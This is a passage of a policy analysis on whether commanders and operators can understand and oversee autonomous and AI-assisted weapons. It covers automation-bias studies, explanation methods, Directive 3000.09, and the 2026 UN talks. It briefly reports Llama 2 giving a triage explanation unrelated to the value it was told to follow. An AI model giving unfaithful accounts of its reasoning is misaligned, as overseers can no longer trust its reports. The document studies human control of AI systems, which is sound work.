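bias = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A more negative bias means a stronger tendency to agree. Suppose a new display raises *H* from 75% to 85% while *F* stays at 40%. Sensitivity rises from 0.93 to 1.29, which looks like a clear success. Bias moves from −0.21 to −0.39, and people still accept four wrong recommendations in ten. For a weapon, that would mean approving more correct attacks without stopping any more mistaken ones. Anyone buying such a display should therefore ask for the two rates separately.

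In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, people given more transparency rejected less of the wrong advice and were worse at telling good advice from bad. One possible reason is that a detailed display looks like evidence of careful work, even to someone who has not checked it.

Agreeing with automation can be a good decision, since automation is often right. USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, tested 17 military aviators with automation that was 70% or 90% reliable and found that relying on it significantly improved their performance. A useful display would make operators more sceptical only when the automation is likely to be wrong.

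A confidence label is meant to help people judge when to accept the software's advice. Half of the 131 students also saw a label rating the software as "highly" confident (90%) or "somewhat" confident (60%). They used the labels, but with no overall benefit. When the label was "somewhat" confident, students rejected more of both the wrong and the correct advice. In a choice between two vehicles, advice that is right 60% of the time is still worth taking unless the person has better evidence. By contrast, in McGuirl and Sarter's 2006 study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots gained by rejecting it.

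Confidence may be more useful for decisions about force, because the two kinds of error are not equally bad. Suppose a mistaken attack is *k* times as bad as a missed target. Attacking is then justified only if the probability *p* that the target is correct satisfies

*p* > *k* / (*k* + 1)

If *k* is 9, the minimum is 90%. An operator who sees "60%" can hold fire at once, without knowing why the figure is low. This works only if the percentage is accurate where the weapon is operating, and a recognition program's raw score may not be.

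Time pressure makes errors harder to catch. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice about unmanned vehicles. People noticed fewer of the machine's errors when they had 12 seconds. The fuller display again helped them accept correct advice more than it helped them reject wrong advice. Even 12 seconds is about four times what an operator would have for each missile in the earlier example of twenty missiles approaching a ship.

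### The time it takes to check

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) argues that people need time to check a fast machine's output, which reduces the extra decision time such machines are often said to give commanders. The argument concerns early warning of nuclear attack, where less than 30 minutes typically pass between launch and impact. Someone must verify a warning because a rare false alarm could start a nuclear war, and an opaque system makes verification slower.

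If people need time *H* to make the assessment themselves, the machine takes *M*, and checking its answer takes *C*, then

time gained = *H* − (*M* + *C*)

Suppose analysts need 6 minutes to decide from the sensor data whether an attack is under way, and the machine needs 10 seconds. If analysts can check the machine's answer in 4 minutes, leaders gain 1 minute 50 seconds, but if the check takes 8 minutes, leaders lose 2 minutes 10 seconds. Checking can take longer than the original task because analysts may have to examine the sensor data and work out why the machine disagrees with them.

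The same calculation applies to the ship's crew, who had 57 seconds to launch against twenty slow missiles and needed ten seconds to judge each contact. The machine times and checking times below are also assumptions.

| Procedure | Average time per contact | Contacts handled in 57 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A person judges each contact | 10 s | 5 |
| The machine takes 1 s, then a person checks for 4 s | 5 s | 11 |
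| A person checks only the doubtful fifth, for 8 s each | 2.6 s | All 20 |
| The machine decides alone | 1 s | All 20 |

If the crew tries to check every contact, it can handle more than twice as many, but nine still go unexamined. Checking only the doubtful contacts fits the time available, but it relies on the machine to mark them correctly. If the machine misidentifies 5% of contacts and marks three-fifths of those as doubtful, 2% of contacts are wrong and unmarked. An on-screen explanation would not help the crew catch these errors, because nobody would be looking at the unmarked contacts. Among twenty contacts, the chance of at least one such error is about 33%.

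A good display can shorten an operator's check. The 131 students reached correct decisions faster with the fuller display. But they caught no more errors than with the simpler one, so they may have been faster partly because they agreed with the system more readily.

Commanders can also create a shortage of time. Amoroso and colleagues discuss reports by the magazines +972 and Local Call about AI systems that Israel's armed forces allegedly used to propose bombing targets in Gaza. These systems advised people and were not autonomous weapons. One anonymous source said staff spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. Another said automation had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. Reviewing 100 targets for half an hour each would take 50 hours, or six to seven people working eight-hour shifts. If the reports are right, the shortage of time came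 largely from how commanders organised the work, and hiring more reviewers or approving fewer targets would have eased it.

### Explainable AI and its main methods

DARPA announced its Explainable AI programme in August 2016, six years before its In the Moment programme. Explainable AI funded research into systems that could explain their outputs, so that soldiers could understand the systems and trust them to the right degree. Also in 2016, the Defense Science Board listed barriers to trust in autonomous systems, including low predictability and the difficulty of observing and auditing what the systems do.

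The main kinds of explanation differ in how much time they require. To compare them, imagine that recognition software gives a boat a score of 0.91 for "armed attacker".

Feature highlights mark the parts of the input that most affected the output. A system can find them by hiding each part in turn and measuring how far the score falls. If hiding the boat's wake lowers the score to 0.88, the wake hardly matters. If hiding a long object on deck lowers it to 0.35, the label depends mainly on that object. An operator with half a minute could zoom in and see that the object is a pole for fishing nets, but one with three seconds would probably see a highlighted object on an "attacker" and feel more certain of the label.

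Highlights can reveal more when engineers study them across many pictures before deployment. Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, describes a network that appeared to distinguish wolves from dogs but had learned to look for snow in the background. Highlights on a series of pictures would repeatedly fall on the snow.

Example-based explanations show past cases that the software treats as similar to the current one. If the closest matches are all patrol boats photographed in clear weather, a commander planning a mission in fog has a reason to ask for more tests. Comparing pictures takes too long during a fast engagement.

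A contrast shows what would have changed the result. For instance, the software might have labelled the boat "fishing vessel" if the boat had been moving at 15 knots instead of 25. Planners can use contrasts to look for harmless behaviour that would trigger an attack, such as a fishing crew racing home ahead of a storm. They can read a contrast directly from the rule in an Aegis doctrine statement, but for a neural network, software has to search for one by changing the input and running the network again, and it may find several that are equally good.

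The system's confidence level is the quickest information to read, and an operator can use it in seconds if everyone has agreed beforehand what to do at each level. But it doesn't show what might be wrong.

Replay reconstructs an engagement from recorded sensor data, settings and screens. It is useful only afterwards, in an investigation or in training, but people can pause it at any point and apply the slower methods there. They can also change one input and rerun the software to see whether it would have acted differently.

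### Are human decisions any easier to explain?

In *I, Black Box*, Kovite (2019) argues that critics of opaque machines overestimate how well people can explain themselves. Kovite, a lawyer at the American Red Cross and a US Army reservist, relies on psychology experiments in which people gave sincere but false reasons for their choices.

In one experiment, people memorised pairs of words. Those who had seen "ocean–moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a brand of detergent. When explaining their choice, they never mentioned the words but gave other reasons, such as that their mothers used Tide. In another experiment, people chose the more attractive of two photographed women, and the researcher sometimes secretly swapped the pictures. People noticed only a quarter of the swaps. After the others, they readily explained why they preferred the woman they had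 rejected.

Kovite concludes that an explainable machine could give commanders a more accurate account of a decision than a soldier could. In one of her examples, from Afghanistan in 2011, American soldiers called in an air attack on girls cutting grass with sickles, whom they mistook for armed men building a fighting position. The soldiers had come under attack in that area every day of the previous week, which probably affected what they saw. The Vincennes inquiry also supports her point, since the crew reported that the aircraft was descending while their own computers recorded it climbing.

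Her argument depends on the machine's explanation accurately describing how it reached its decision. A program that produces plausible reasons after the fact has the same fault as the people in the experiments. When Hu and colleagues tested Llama 2 on triage, for example, its explanation included an argument unrelated to the value they had told it to follow. Kovite herself quotes a paper from the DARPA programme which warns that it is unethical to win trust with a simplified explanation whose limits users cannot understand.

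Another reply is that people can be questioned, trained and punished. An investigator can ask a soldier about things that no sensor recorded, such as what a colleague said or what the soldier expected to see. The answers may be wrong, but investigators can compare them with other testimony. Schwarz adds that an operator often knows the background, preferences and biases of the commander who gives an order, and so has some basis for challenging it. The operator rarely knows as much about a machine's training data.

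Investigators can rerun a software decision with one fact changed, which they cannot do with a soldier's decision, if someone has kept the data and the exact version of the software. Engineers can also correct every copy of a program at once, although a bad correction will spread just as quickly.

Punishment is different because it gives people, but not machines, a reason to take care. But it can also discourage people from overruling a machine. Amoroso and colleagues note that an operator who rejects the machine's advice may take the blame if that goes wrong, while one who accepts bad advice can blame the AI. An armed force that wants operators to question machines would have to protect those who do so for good reasons.

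Kovite's evidence is a good reason not to treat human testimony as a complete explanation. A machine's record may show what happened more accurately than a soldier's memory, but people still have to answer for an attack and justify having used the machine there.

### Schwarz's objection to the interface

Schwarz, a political theorist, thinks better displays may reduce people's part in the decision. An interface selects what the operator sees and which actions are easy to take. The faster and more complex the system behind it, the more selective the interface must be, and the more it directs the operator's attention. In her view, the human becomes one component of a system designed for speed, with little room for doubt or mercy.

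One of her examples is ATLAS, a US Army programme meant to help the crews of ground vehicles find and engage targets three times faster. The software lists "objects of interest" and the operator makes the final choice, but someone who sees only a list of possible targets may not look for reasons not to attack any of them. Amoroso and colleagues describe a related habit that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called "what you see is all there is", in which people build a story from the information in front of them and neglect what is missing.

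The experiments with unmanned vehicles don't rule this out. In the main ones, people chose between Plan A and Plan B, so their scores would look equally good whether or not a display made them less likely to think of a third plan.

But Schwarz's conclusion that such systems cannot preserve meaningful moral agency is too general. In Mercado's experiment, notes on uncertainty led people to reject the machine more often when it was wrong. Designers could also include "attack nothing" among the choices, show what the sensors cannot see, or have operators record their own judgement before the machine's answer appears. Recording it first would make that judgement more independent, but would lose any time the machine might have saved. Frequent software updates are a harder problem. Schwarz argues that they prevent operators from forming a reliable idea of how a system behaves, and no screen layout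 can replace experience with the system.

### Choosing a display for the time available

The table matches displays to stages of use. The second row has the best experimental support. The other rows are based more on how long each method takes than on direct tests with weapons crews.

| Stage | Decision people face | Displays that suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, with hours or days | Whether to use this system here, and with which settings | Test results for similar conditions, highlights across many cases, examples, contrasts |
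| Supervision, with about half a minute or more per decision | Whether to accept a particular recommendation | The plan, its main reasons and its uncertainty, beside independent evidence |
| Fast engagement, with seconds | Whether to stop the system or leave it in its present mode | Current mode, next action, expected result, and a warning when conditions leave the planned range |
| Review | What happened, and what to change | Replay, the operator's screens, and reruns with altered inputs |

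For fast engagements, Chen's suggestion to show the plan and expected result without the reasons is sensible, but it needs testing with trained crews. Patriot operators had to press a tab to see a track's speed, so designers should also put the one or two measurements most likely to expose an error where the operator is already looking.

Operators might also choose how much detail to see. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) compared this arrangement with fixed displays. Choosing would take time, so in a fast engagement a crew would have to settle on a display beforehand.

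An armed force could test any of these displays by inserting known errors into realistic exercises and counting how many the crew catches in the time a real engagement would allow. It should also count how often the crew stops a correct action, because a crew that rejected every action would also catch every error. If the crew catches no more errors with the explanation than without it, the explanation is not a safeguard for that decision, even if operators like it.

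## The US directive: what commanders and operators must be able to understand

The main US rules on what weapons crews must understand are in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It requires displays that trained operators can understand, and training that teaches operators and commanders what a weapon can and cannot do. It does not require anyone to follow how the weapon makes decisions during an attack.

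### Which version applies

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The deadline was 3 September, but as of early December the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version.

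The memorandum gives few clues about what will change. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) quotes its call for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". An update could increase or reduce human involvement in each attack and still be consistent with that passage.

The 2023 directive keeps much of the 2012 version. The 2012 text, as Work quotes it, required a weapon to finish its engagements within a time that matched its commander's intentions. The 2023 text adds geographic area and other limits to this requirement. It also applies the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI, one of which is that the people involved should have "an appropriate understanding of the technology".

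### Who has to understand what

The directive's central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". Its more specific clauses require different kinds of understanding from different people.

| People | What they must be able to understand or do |
|---|---|
| Trained operators | Tell which actions are theirs and which are the system's, see the system's status, and switch its functions on and off |
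| Operators and commanders | Know how the weapon's autonomy works, what it can do and what its limits are, including when an enemy interferes |
| "Relevant personnel" | Audit and explain the technologies and data sources |
| Three senior officials | Verify most of this for certain autonomous weapons before fielding |

The clause on operators fits the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003 well, since in Hawley's account the tactical director did not realise that readying the Patriot launchers would make them fire. A display that clearly showed what the system would do might have prevented that.

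The same clause would have helped the crew of the Vincennes less. Feedback on "system status" covers things like the current mode and any faults, and a crew can know all of that and still be wrong about the aircraft it is tracking.

Operators must also have clear procedures for deactivating the system's functions, but the directive does not require that they be able to use them at every moment. For example, an Aegis officer can turn a key to deactivate functions during a fight, while the crew of a drone with no radio link can deactivate its functions only before launch.

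The directive says the technologies and data must be "explainable by relevant personnel", so the explanation must come from people rather than the system, and those people may be engineers. An engineer might satisfy the clause by describing how her team trained a recognition program and which pictures they used, even if nobody can say why the program chose one truck over another.

The armed services must certify that operators are ready to use the weapon with appropriate judgement and care, and must review the training periodically. The directive sets no pass mark, and Hawley's doubts about what "adequately trained" means for a Patriot crew suggest that setting one would be hard.

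### Testing against an enemy who adapts

Testing and training must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against enemies who change their methods and use feasible countermeasures. Testers must also look for unanticipated emergent behaviour.

If one decoy design in a thousand fools a weapon's recognition software, tests with randomly chosen decoys would show a failure rate of 0.1%, but an enemy who discovered that design could use it every time. An April 2026 paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, gives an example from research in which a few pieces of tape on a stop sign made an image-recognition system read it as a speed limit sign.

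Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon's algorithms with new data. Reprogramming helps engineers correct weaknesses, but each correction makes what crews have learned a little less reliable. Software changes must also go through further tests to check that critical safety features still work. Automated tests might keep up with a supplier's overnight updates, but periodic reviews of training could not.

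### Stopping or asking when the limits no longer hold

The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within limits on time, area and other conditions that match what its commander and operators intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get an operator's input before continuing. This requirement suits fast weapons because people set the limits beforehand and the machine applies them, but the machine has to detect that it is about to break one.

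A weapon needs only a clock to measure time, but staying within an area is harder when an enemy jams satellite navigation. For example, a drone might have to search a square 2 km on each side, with a position error that grows by 50 m for every minute without a satellite signal. After ten minutes it could be 500 m from its estimated position. To be sure of staying inside the square, it has to keep 500 m from every edge, which leaves a quarter of the area. After twenty minutes there is nowhere it can safely search, and it should stop.

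Limits that depend on what is in the area are harder still. A commander may intend an attack only if no civilians are nearby, but software that mistakes a bus for an army truck will not detect that this condition is not met. Asking an operator for input also requires a working link, so a drone out of contact can only end the engagement.

### Reviews, exemptions and waivers

The directive requires three senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before fielding. They check that the weapon's design allows human judgement, that its interfaces are understandable, and that it accounts for the risk to anyone who is not a target. The directive does not require a human in or on the loop at every step, though Work notes that some readers think it does.

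Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against time-critical or saturation attacks, provided they engage equipment rather than people. Aegis and Patriot generally appear to fit that description, so the weapons with the best-documented accidents need no senior review. The clauses on testing, interfaces and training still apply to them.

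This exemption could be narrower than it looks, because the definition of a supervised weapon requires that operators be able to intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If a crew has under three seconds for each missile, as in the earlier example of twenty missiles, someone could argue that the weapon doesn't meet the definition. But the definition concerns what designers intended to provide, so a stop button might be enough.

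The review also limits how far commanders may tailor a weapon, because a substantial change in its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures can require new approvals. Suppose the commander of the armed escort vessel described earlier wants to use an advance control directive to replace live permission to fire with permission stored in an order. This would turn the vessel into an unsupervised autonomous weapon, so the commander could not make the change alone unless officials had already approved the vessel for such use.

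Under the directive's definitions, a particular formation of tanks counts as a "specific target group", but a model of tank does not. So if a crew tells a drone to attack any military truck it finds, the crew has not selected the targets in the Pentagon's sense, and the drone counts as autonomous.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The duties on interfaces, testing and human judgement still apply, but the senior officials no longer check whether they have been met. The people building the weapon are also probably in a hurry at that point.

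### Work's principles

In 2021, Work observed that the 2012 version of the directive barely addressed the connection between a person's decision to use an autonomous weapon and what the weapon then does. He proposed seven principles for using such weapons in combat, three of which deal with this connection.

His fourth principle requires sufficient information about the weapon, the target and the surroundings. He argues that without it, the person using the weapon cannot validly judge whether the attack is lawful. Under the fifth, once a person has started a sequence meant to end in lethal force, the weapon may complete it within authorised limits without further oversight. Under the sixth, the standard of human judgement is met as long as the weapon's choice of target belongs to a sequence tied directly to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack.

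The forty skeets show why he rejects constant supervision. A single dispenser can attack vehicles across an area of about 1,500 by 500 feet. Forty supervisors would have almost no time to act and would know little more than the person who chose the vehicles.

That last point depends on the size of the area. The search box for LOCAAS, the munition the Pentagon never fielded, was about 2,300 times as large. Someone who launches a weapon into a box that size may know almost nothing about what the weapon will encounter, yet the launch could still start a deliberate sequence. In that case, only the fourth principle guards against a poorly informed attack.

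Work partly anticipates this when he writes that if a step in an attack is significantly uncertain, people must take responsibility for the uncertainty. But commanders can accept blame for an outcome they could not have foreseen, and that does not help the people the weapon hits. His principles work better if the fourth is a condition of the other two, so that searching a wider area or for a longer time requires more information before launch.

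### A minimum of five seconds

ARI instead wants Congress to require a fixed minimum of five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Operational commanders could waive the minimum if a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. The law would exclude defensive systems that must respond without delay.

ARI bases the number on research into how quickly people grasp a situation. It argues that people cannot form even a minimal picture in less than about three seconds. Their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds, after which extra time helps less. ARI cites a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars and Canadian research on telling friend from foe. The driving study is a weak guide to weapons, because a driver has to see where the other cars are, while an operator has to judge what a distant object is and whether attacking it would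 be lawful.

ARI also writes that when an engagement takes ten seconds or less, the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless because operators can't process and override a recommendation in time. If so, five seconds is too short. ARI answers that five seconds is a minimum, near the bottom of the range in which human judgement is possible.

The rule's effect would depend largely on when the five seconds began. If they began when a pilot chose a group of vehicles for the skeets, the pilot would nearly always have more than five seconds, so the rule would have almost no effect. If they began when each skeet found its vehicle, using the weapon would always require a waiver.

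A better argument for the proposal is that armed forces would have to justify taking a person out of the decision, and Congress would be told when they did. The directive's senior review does some of this, but the Pentagon can waive or rewrite it internally. The proposal's weakness is that an enemy who jams radio links would make waivers necessary on almost every drone mission, and commanders might soon treat notifying Congress as routine paperwork.

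### Time to decide and grounds to decide

ARI accepts that time is "necessary but insufficient" and that operators also need training, good displays and commanders who expect them to question the machine. The reported 20-second approvals of AI-selected targets in Gaza show that operators can have time to approve a target without having grounds to do so. That figure comes from a single anonymous source who spoke to +972 and Local Call, and it may not be typical.

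Twenty seconds is four times ARI's minimum, but a check that mainly confirmed the target was a man could not distinguish a fighter from a male civilian. Suppose 5 of every 100 proposed targets are mistakes, and 4 of those 5 are men. Confirming that each target is male would catch one mistake and miss the other four, even if staff spent 20 minutes on each target.

The earlier cases give similar results when tested against a five-second rule.

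| Case | Time people had | Effect of a five-second minimum | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air Flight 655 | Less than a minute, by Crist's estimate | None, already met | A correct report of the aircraft's height |
| Tornado, 2003 | About a minute | None, already met | Evidence that did not come from Patriot itself |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Seconds | Probably excluded as time-critical defence | In Hawley's account, knowledge of what automatic mode would do |
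| Gaza approvals, as reported | About 20 seconds | None, already met | Evidence that the man was a fighter |
| Drones near Bakhmut, as reported | None after launch | A waiver or no launch | Knowledge of who was in the area |

ARI cites the Patriot accidents as evidence for its proposal. It puts the time in the Tornado case at less than ten seconds, while the table gives a minute. Even on ARI's figure, the Patriot crew may have had the five seconds it asks for. A pause might have helped most in the F/A-18 case, because the tactical director could have seen that the system was about to fire. But the battery was defending against what looked like a ballistic missile, so the exclusion would probably have applied.

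The Gaza systems only proposed targets. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, so it would probably not cover comparable American software, even if staff approved its suggestions with almost no review. A minimum that applies only to autonomous engagements would not cover such software either.

### Fixed rules or flexible wording

Speed is part of the case for redesigning oversight in 2026. ARI argues that human supervision turns into rubber-stamping as machines propose targets faster, and that rules become harder to impose once armed forces depend on a system. According to NDTV, the targeting doctrine that the US military revised in April says the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

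The Pentagon is also reorganising quickly, with plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command that would begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The memo also called for the services to receive instructions on robotics career fields by 4 December 2026. Specialist careers could give crews the long experience that Patriot operators lacked, although the memo states the command's mission as building unmanned forces rapidly and cheaply.

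The case for flexible wording is that weapons differ too much for one fixed time to suit them all. Five seconds is impossible for a skeet, a large share of the time available to a ship under missile attack, and very little for staff planning a strike over several hours. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" can apply to all three.

But flexible wording needs people who will decide what is appropriate and check that others comply. An October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, suggests such people are scarce. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of officials from ten military AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their project after deployment, and four said their project's requirements were not aligned with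 the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. The office that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten posts. The survey covered ten of more than 300 projects, not all of them weapons and some at an early stage, so it can't show how common the problem is.

Suppliers may also become a weaker outside check on how the military uses AI. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on being able to use it in any way it considered lawful, according to AP. NSPM-11 orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products, according to Mondaq. If companies can't set limits by contract, limits on military use will depend more on the Pentagon's own rules.

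Flexible wording seems right for the time available, which varies between weapons, but too weak for the evidence a person needs. An updated directive could keep the word "appropriate" and require officials to state, for each weapon and type of mission, what a person must know about the target from sources other than the weapon. It could also require them to record how many deliberately inserted errors crews caught in the time available. Both requirements should also cover software that only proposes targets.

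ARI's less prominent proposal comes closer to this than its five-second rule does. It would require a document for each AI system, completed before the Pentagon awards a contract, that lists the training data and their gaps, the conditions in which performance is expected to fall, and the uses the system isn't certified for. ARI gives the example of Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis software, whose early training pictures came from the Middle East. The software was of little use in Ukraine until its developers added pictures of the landscape there. A commander who had read about that gap would have known not to rely on it. But the document would need revising whenever an update changed the system's behaviour.

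## The UN text of 2026: from ensuring understanding to making it possible

Directive 3000.09 applies only to the American armed forces. The closest international equivalent is a set of "elements" that a UN expert group adopted in Geneva in September 2026. The elements are not binding, but the United States, Russia and China all accepted them. To get that agreement, delegates weakened or removed several measures about how well people must understand autonomous weapons.

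The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The convention is a framework with five protocols on particular weapons (Permanent Representation of the Netherlands, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*), such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Its 128 member states, which include all the major military powers, set up the expert group in 2016. Decisions need consensus, so a single state can block a measure. An agreed text therefore has the support of the countries most likely to build these weapons, but those countries can also insist on removing what they dislike.

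In 2023 the member states asked the group to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft in 2024 and kept revising it.

### The measures in the December 2025 draft

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of 18 December 2025, would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as required by international humanitarian law, the law on how wars are fought. The draft also lists measures that states "should" take, some of which are meant to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control", the phrase used in the talks for a human role that varies with the circumstances.

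| Measure in the draft | What a designer would have to provide | What a state could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Settings for all four, which the weapon enforces itself | Set them very wide, since the draft gives no figures |
| No significant change to mission parameters by the system without human intervention | Settings that the weapon's software cannot rewrite | Allow changes it considers insignificant |
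| Timely deactivation, or a way for the weapon to disable or destroy itself | A stop command or an automatic cut-off | Launch a weapon that nobody can recall, if it has a timer |
| Understandable interfaces | A display that shows the settings and any changes to them | Use a display that crews understand but that doesn't help them catch errors |
| Testing, guidance and training | Test results for varied conditions, and material to teach from | Choose its own pass mark |

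The prohibition concerns the weapon's effects, so it does not require anyone to understand how the weapon decides. A learned policy that no engineer can interpret could comply if tests showed that its attacks would stay within known limits. The draft resembles the US directive in this respect.

A limit on the number of engagements is the easiest of the four for a machine to enforce, because it only has to count its shots. A limit on target type is the hardest, because the weapon has to recognise targets correctly. Suppose a drone carries six munitions and searches an area where a quarter of the apparent targets are false. If it uses all six, it will attack 1.5 false targets on average. A limit of two engagements reduces that average to 0.5 and caps mistaken attacks at two, even if the recognition software fails completely. But this limit achieves little if a commander launches fifty such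 drones. The draft refers to the "scale of the operation", which suggests that states should count the engagements of all the drones together.

The measure on deactivation is weaker than it first appears because "and/or" joins its two halves, so meeting either one is enough. A drone with no radio link could comply by shutting itself down after 30 minutes. If its crew learned after five minutes that refugees had entered the area, they could not stop it from searching for another 25.

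The provision on displays calls only for "understandable human-machine interfaces", without specifying who must understand them. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed the paragraph containing this provision, but added that people can be meaningfully responsible only if they have meaningful control. For an adaptive weapon, a useful display would show the settings the commander approved alongside those now in force.

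### The limit on in-mission learning

The measure on mission parameters is the only one in the draft that directly addresses learning during a mission. It covers changes "through real-time machine learning" but does not define a mission parameter. The area, duration and target type must count as parameters, since people set them for each mission. It is less clear whether the recognition software counts.

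For example, a drone might have orders to attack only military trucks, while its software keeps learning from camera images and gradually changes which objects it treats as trucks. On a narrow reading, the draft permits this because nobody has changed the order or the settings. A broader reading, which would not permit it, fits the purpose of the measure better, because the commander who approved attacks on trucks can no longer say what the drone will attack.

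The word "significantly" leaves another gap. Suppose the software lowers its confidence threshold by 0.01 at a time. Each step looks trivial, but after twenty steps the threshold has fallen from 0.9 to 0.7. In the earlier example of an area with 10 military trucks and 1,000 other objects, that raises the number of false targets from 2 to 10. Designers could prevent this by comparing each new version with the one the commander approved, rather than with the previous one. In September the chair replaced terms such as "substantially" with "material" because he found them ambiguous, but "material" doesn't specify how large a change has to be either.

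The limit was still in the text on the afternoon of 4 September, a few hours before the group adopted its report. According to a UN transcript, Türkiye understood that the limit would not rule out autonomous functions within parameters a person had already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". This reading is reasonable for navigation, since an armed vessel that steers around an obstacle hasn't changed its orders. It is more worrying for self-protection if that includes opening fire.

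The following week, France listed limits on a system's changes to its own mission parameters among the elements missing from the adopted report. Its statement appears in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a meeting to prepare for that conference. Delegates therefore seem to have dropped the limit on the final evening. The UN makes these transcripts with speech-recognition software and doesn't treat them as official records, but the two statements are consistent.

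Without the limit, a state could field a weapon that learns during a mission and still act consistently with the elements, as long as people could anticipate and limit the weapon's effects. Judging by Lundgren and Wood's objection about testing, that condition would rule out many such weapons. It offers less protection against small changes, which may not alter the effects enough for anyone to notice until something goes wrong.

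### What changed before adoption

The group's final report is dated 4 September, although the meeting ran into the early hours of the next day. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the report "significantly watered down". The table compares the December draft with what the chair, governments and Human Rights Watch have reported about the adopted text.

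| Subject | December 2025 draft | Adopted text, as participants describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | Apparently still prohibited |
| Changes to mission parameters by the system | Human intervention needed for significant changes | Absent, according to France |
| Legal review of modified weapons | States should review modifications with a significant impact | Absent, according to France |
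| Understanding of the weapon | States should ensure that people understand it | States should ensure that people can understand it, according to the chair |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Not mentioned by name | Not mentioned, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Design and development | States must take the measures into account in both | No reference, according to Human Rights Watch |
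| Ethical considerations | Due regard for them | No reference, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law | States "shall refrain" | Removed by the chair on 3 September |

Much like France, the United States said that the group had needed more time to agree when and how states should review modified systems. The lack of agreement matters for tailoring because a supplier could change a learned policy overnight. Under the December draft, a significant change to how the weapon selects targets should have led to a new legal review. National rules may still require one, as the US directive sometimes does.

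The wording in the row on predictability was disputed during drafting. An early version of the draft called on states to make a weapon's effects "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using it. The chair's December draft left this out, and Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked him to restore it. The four qualities were back by July, according to the *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect victims of war and promotes the law that protects them. The ICRC considered these requirements essential and urged states to keep them.

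The objection was that the four words had no agreed meaning in humanitarian law. On 3 September the chair acknowledged this and added an explanation of what each concept required. According to a UN transcript, another delegate suggested a more practical test of whether a weapon is predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. That would have avoided a debate about definitions, but the words were still dropped from the text. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

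Delegates had some reason to worry about "explainable", which can refer to anything from a training manual to an account of a single shot. "Traceable" is easier to define, because a designer can satisfy it by making the weapon record its sensor data, settings and actions. Without a traceability requirement, a state could field a weapon that leaves investigators no record.

It is less clear how much else survived. The chair told the preparatory meeting that the report specifies how people exercise control and judgement, but Panama regretted the loss of some practical guidance on this. Both could be right if delegates kept the general statement and cut some of the detail. Speakers also referred to "control and human judgment" without the qualifier "context-appropriate". Italy added that people may exercise these "directly or indirectly", which would presumably include setting a weapon's limits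 before launch.

Delegates made progress on which weapons the elements cover. Before the consensus vote, the chair stated for the record that a weapon's capability matters, whatever its main purpose. He also distinguished a specific group of targets, such as a formation identified by planners, from a class of targets from which the system chooses. A drone ordered to attack any military truck would therefore count as autonomous, as it does under the US directive. The capability test also suggests that the elements cover Aegis and Patriot, even when crews use them in manual mode.

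### "Are understood" and "can be understood"

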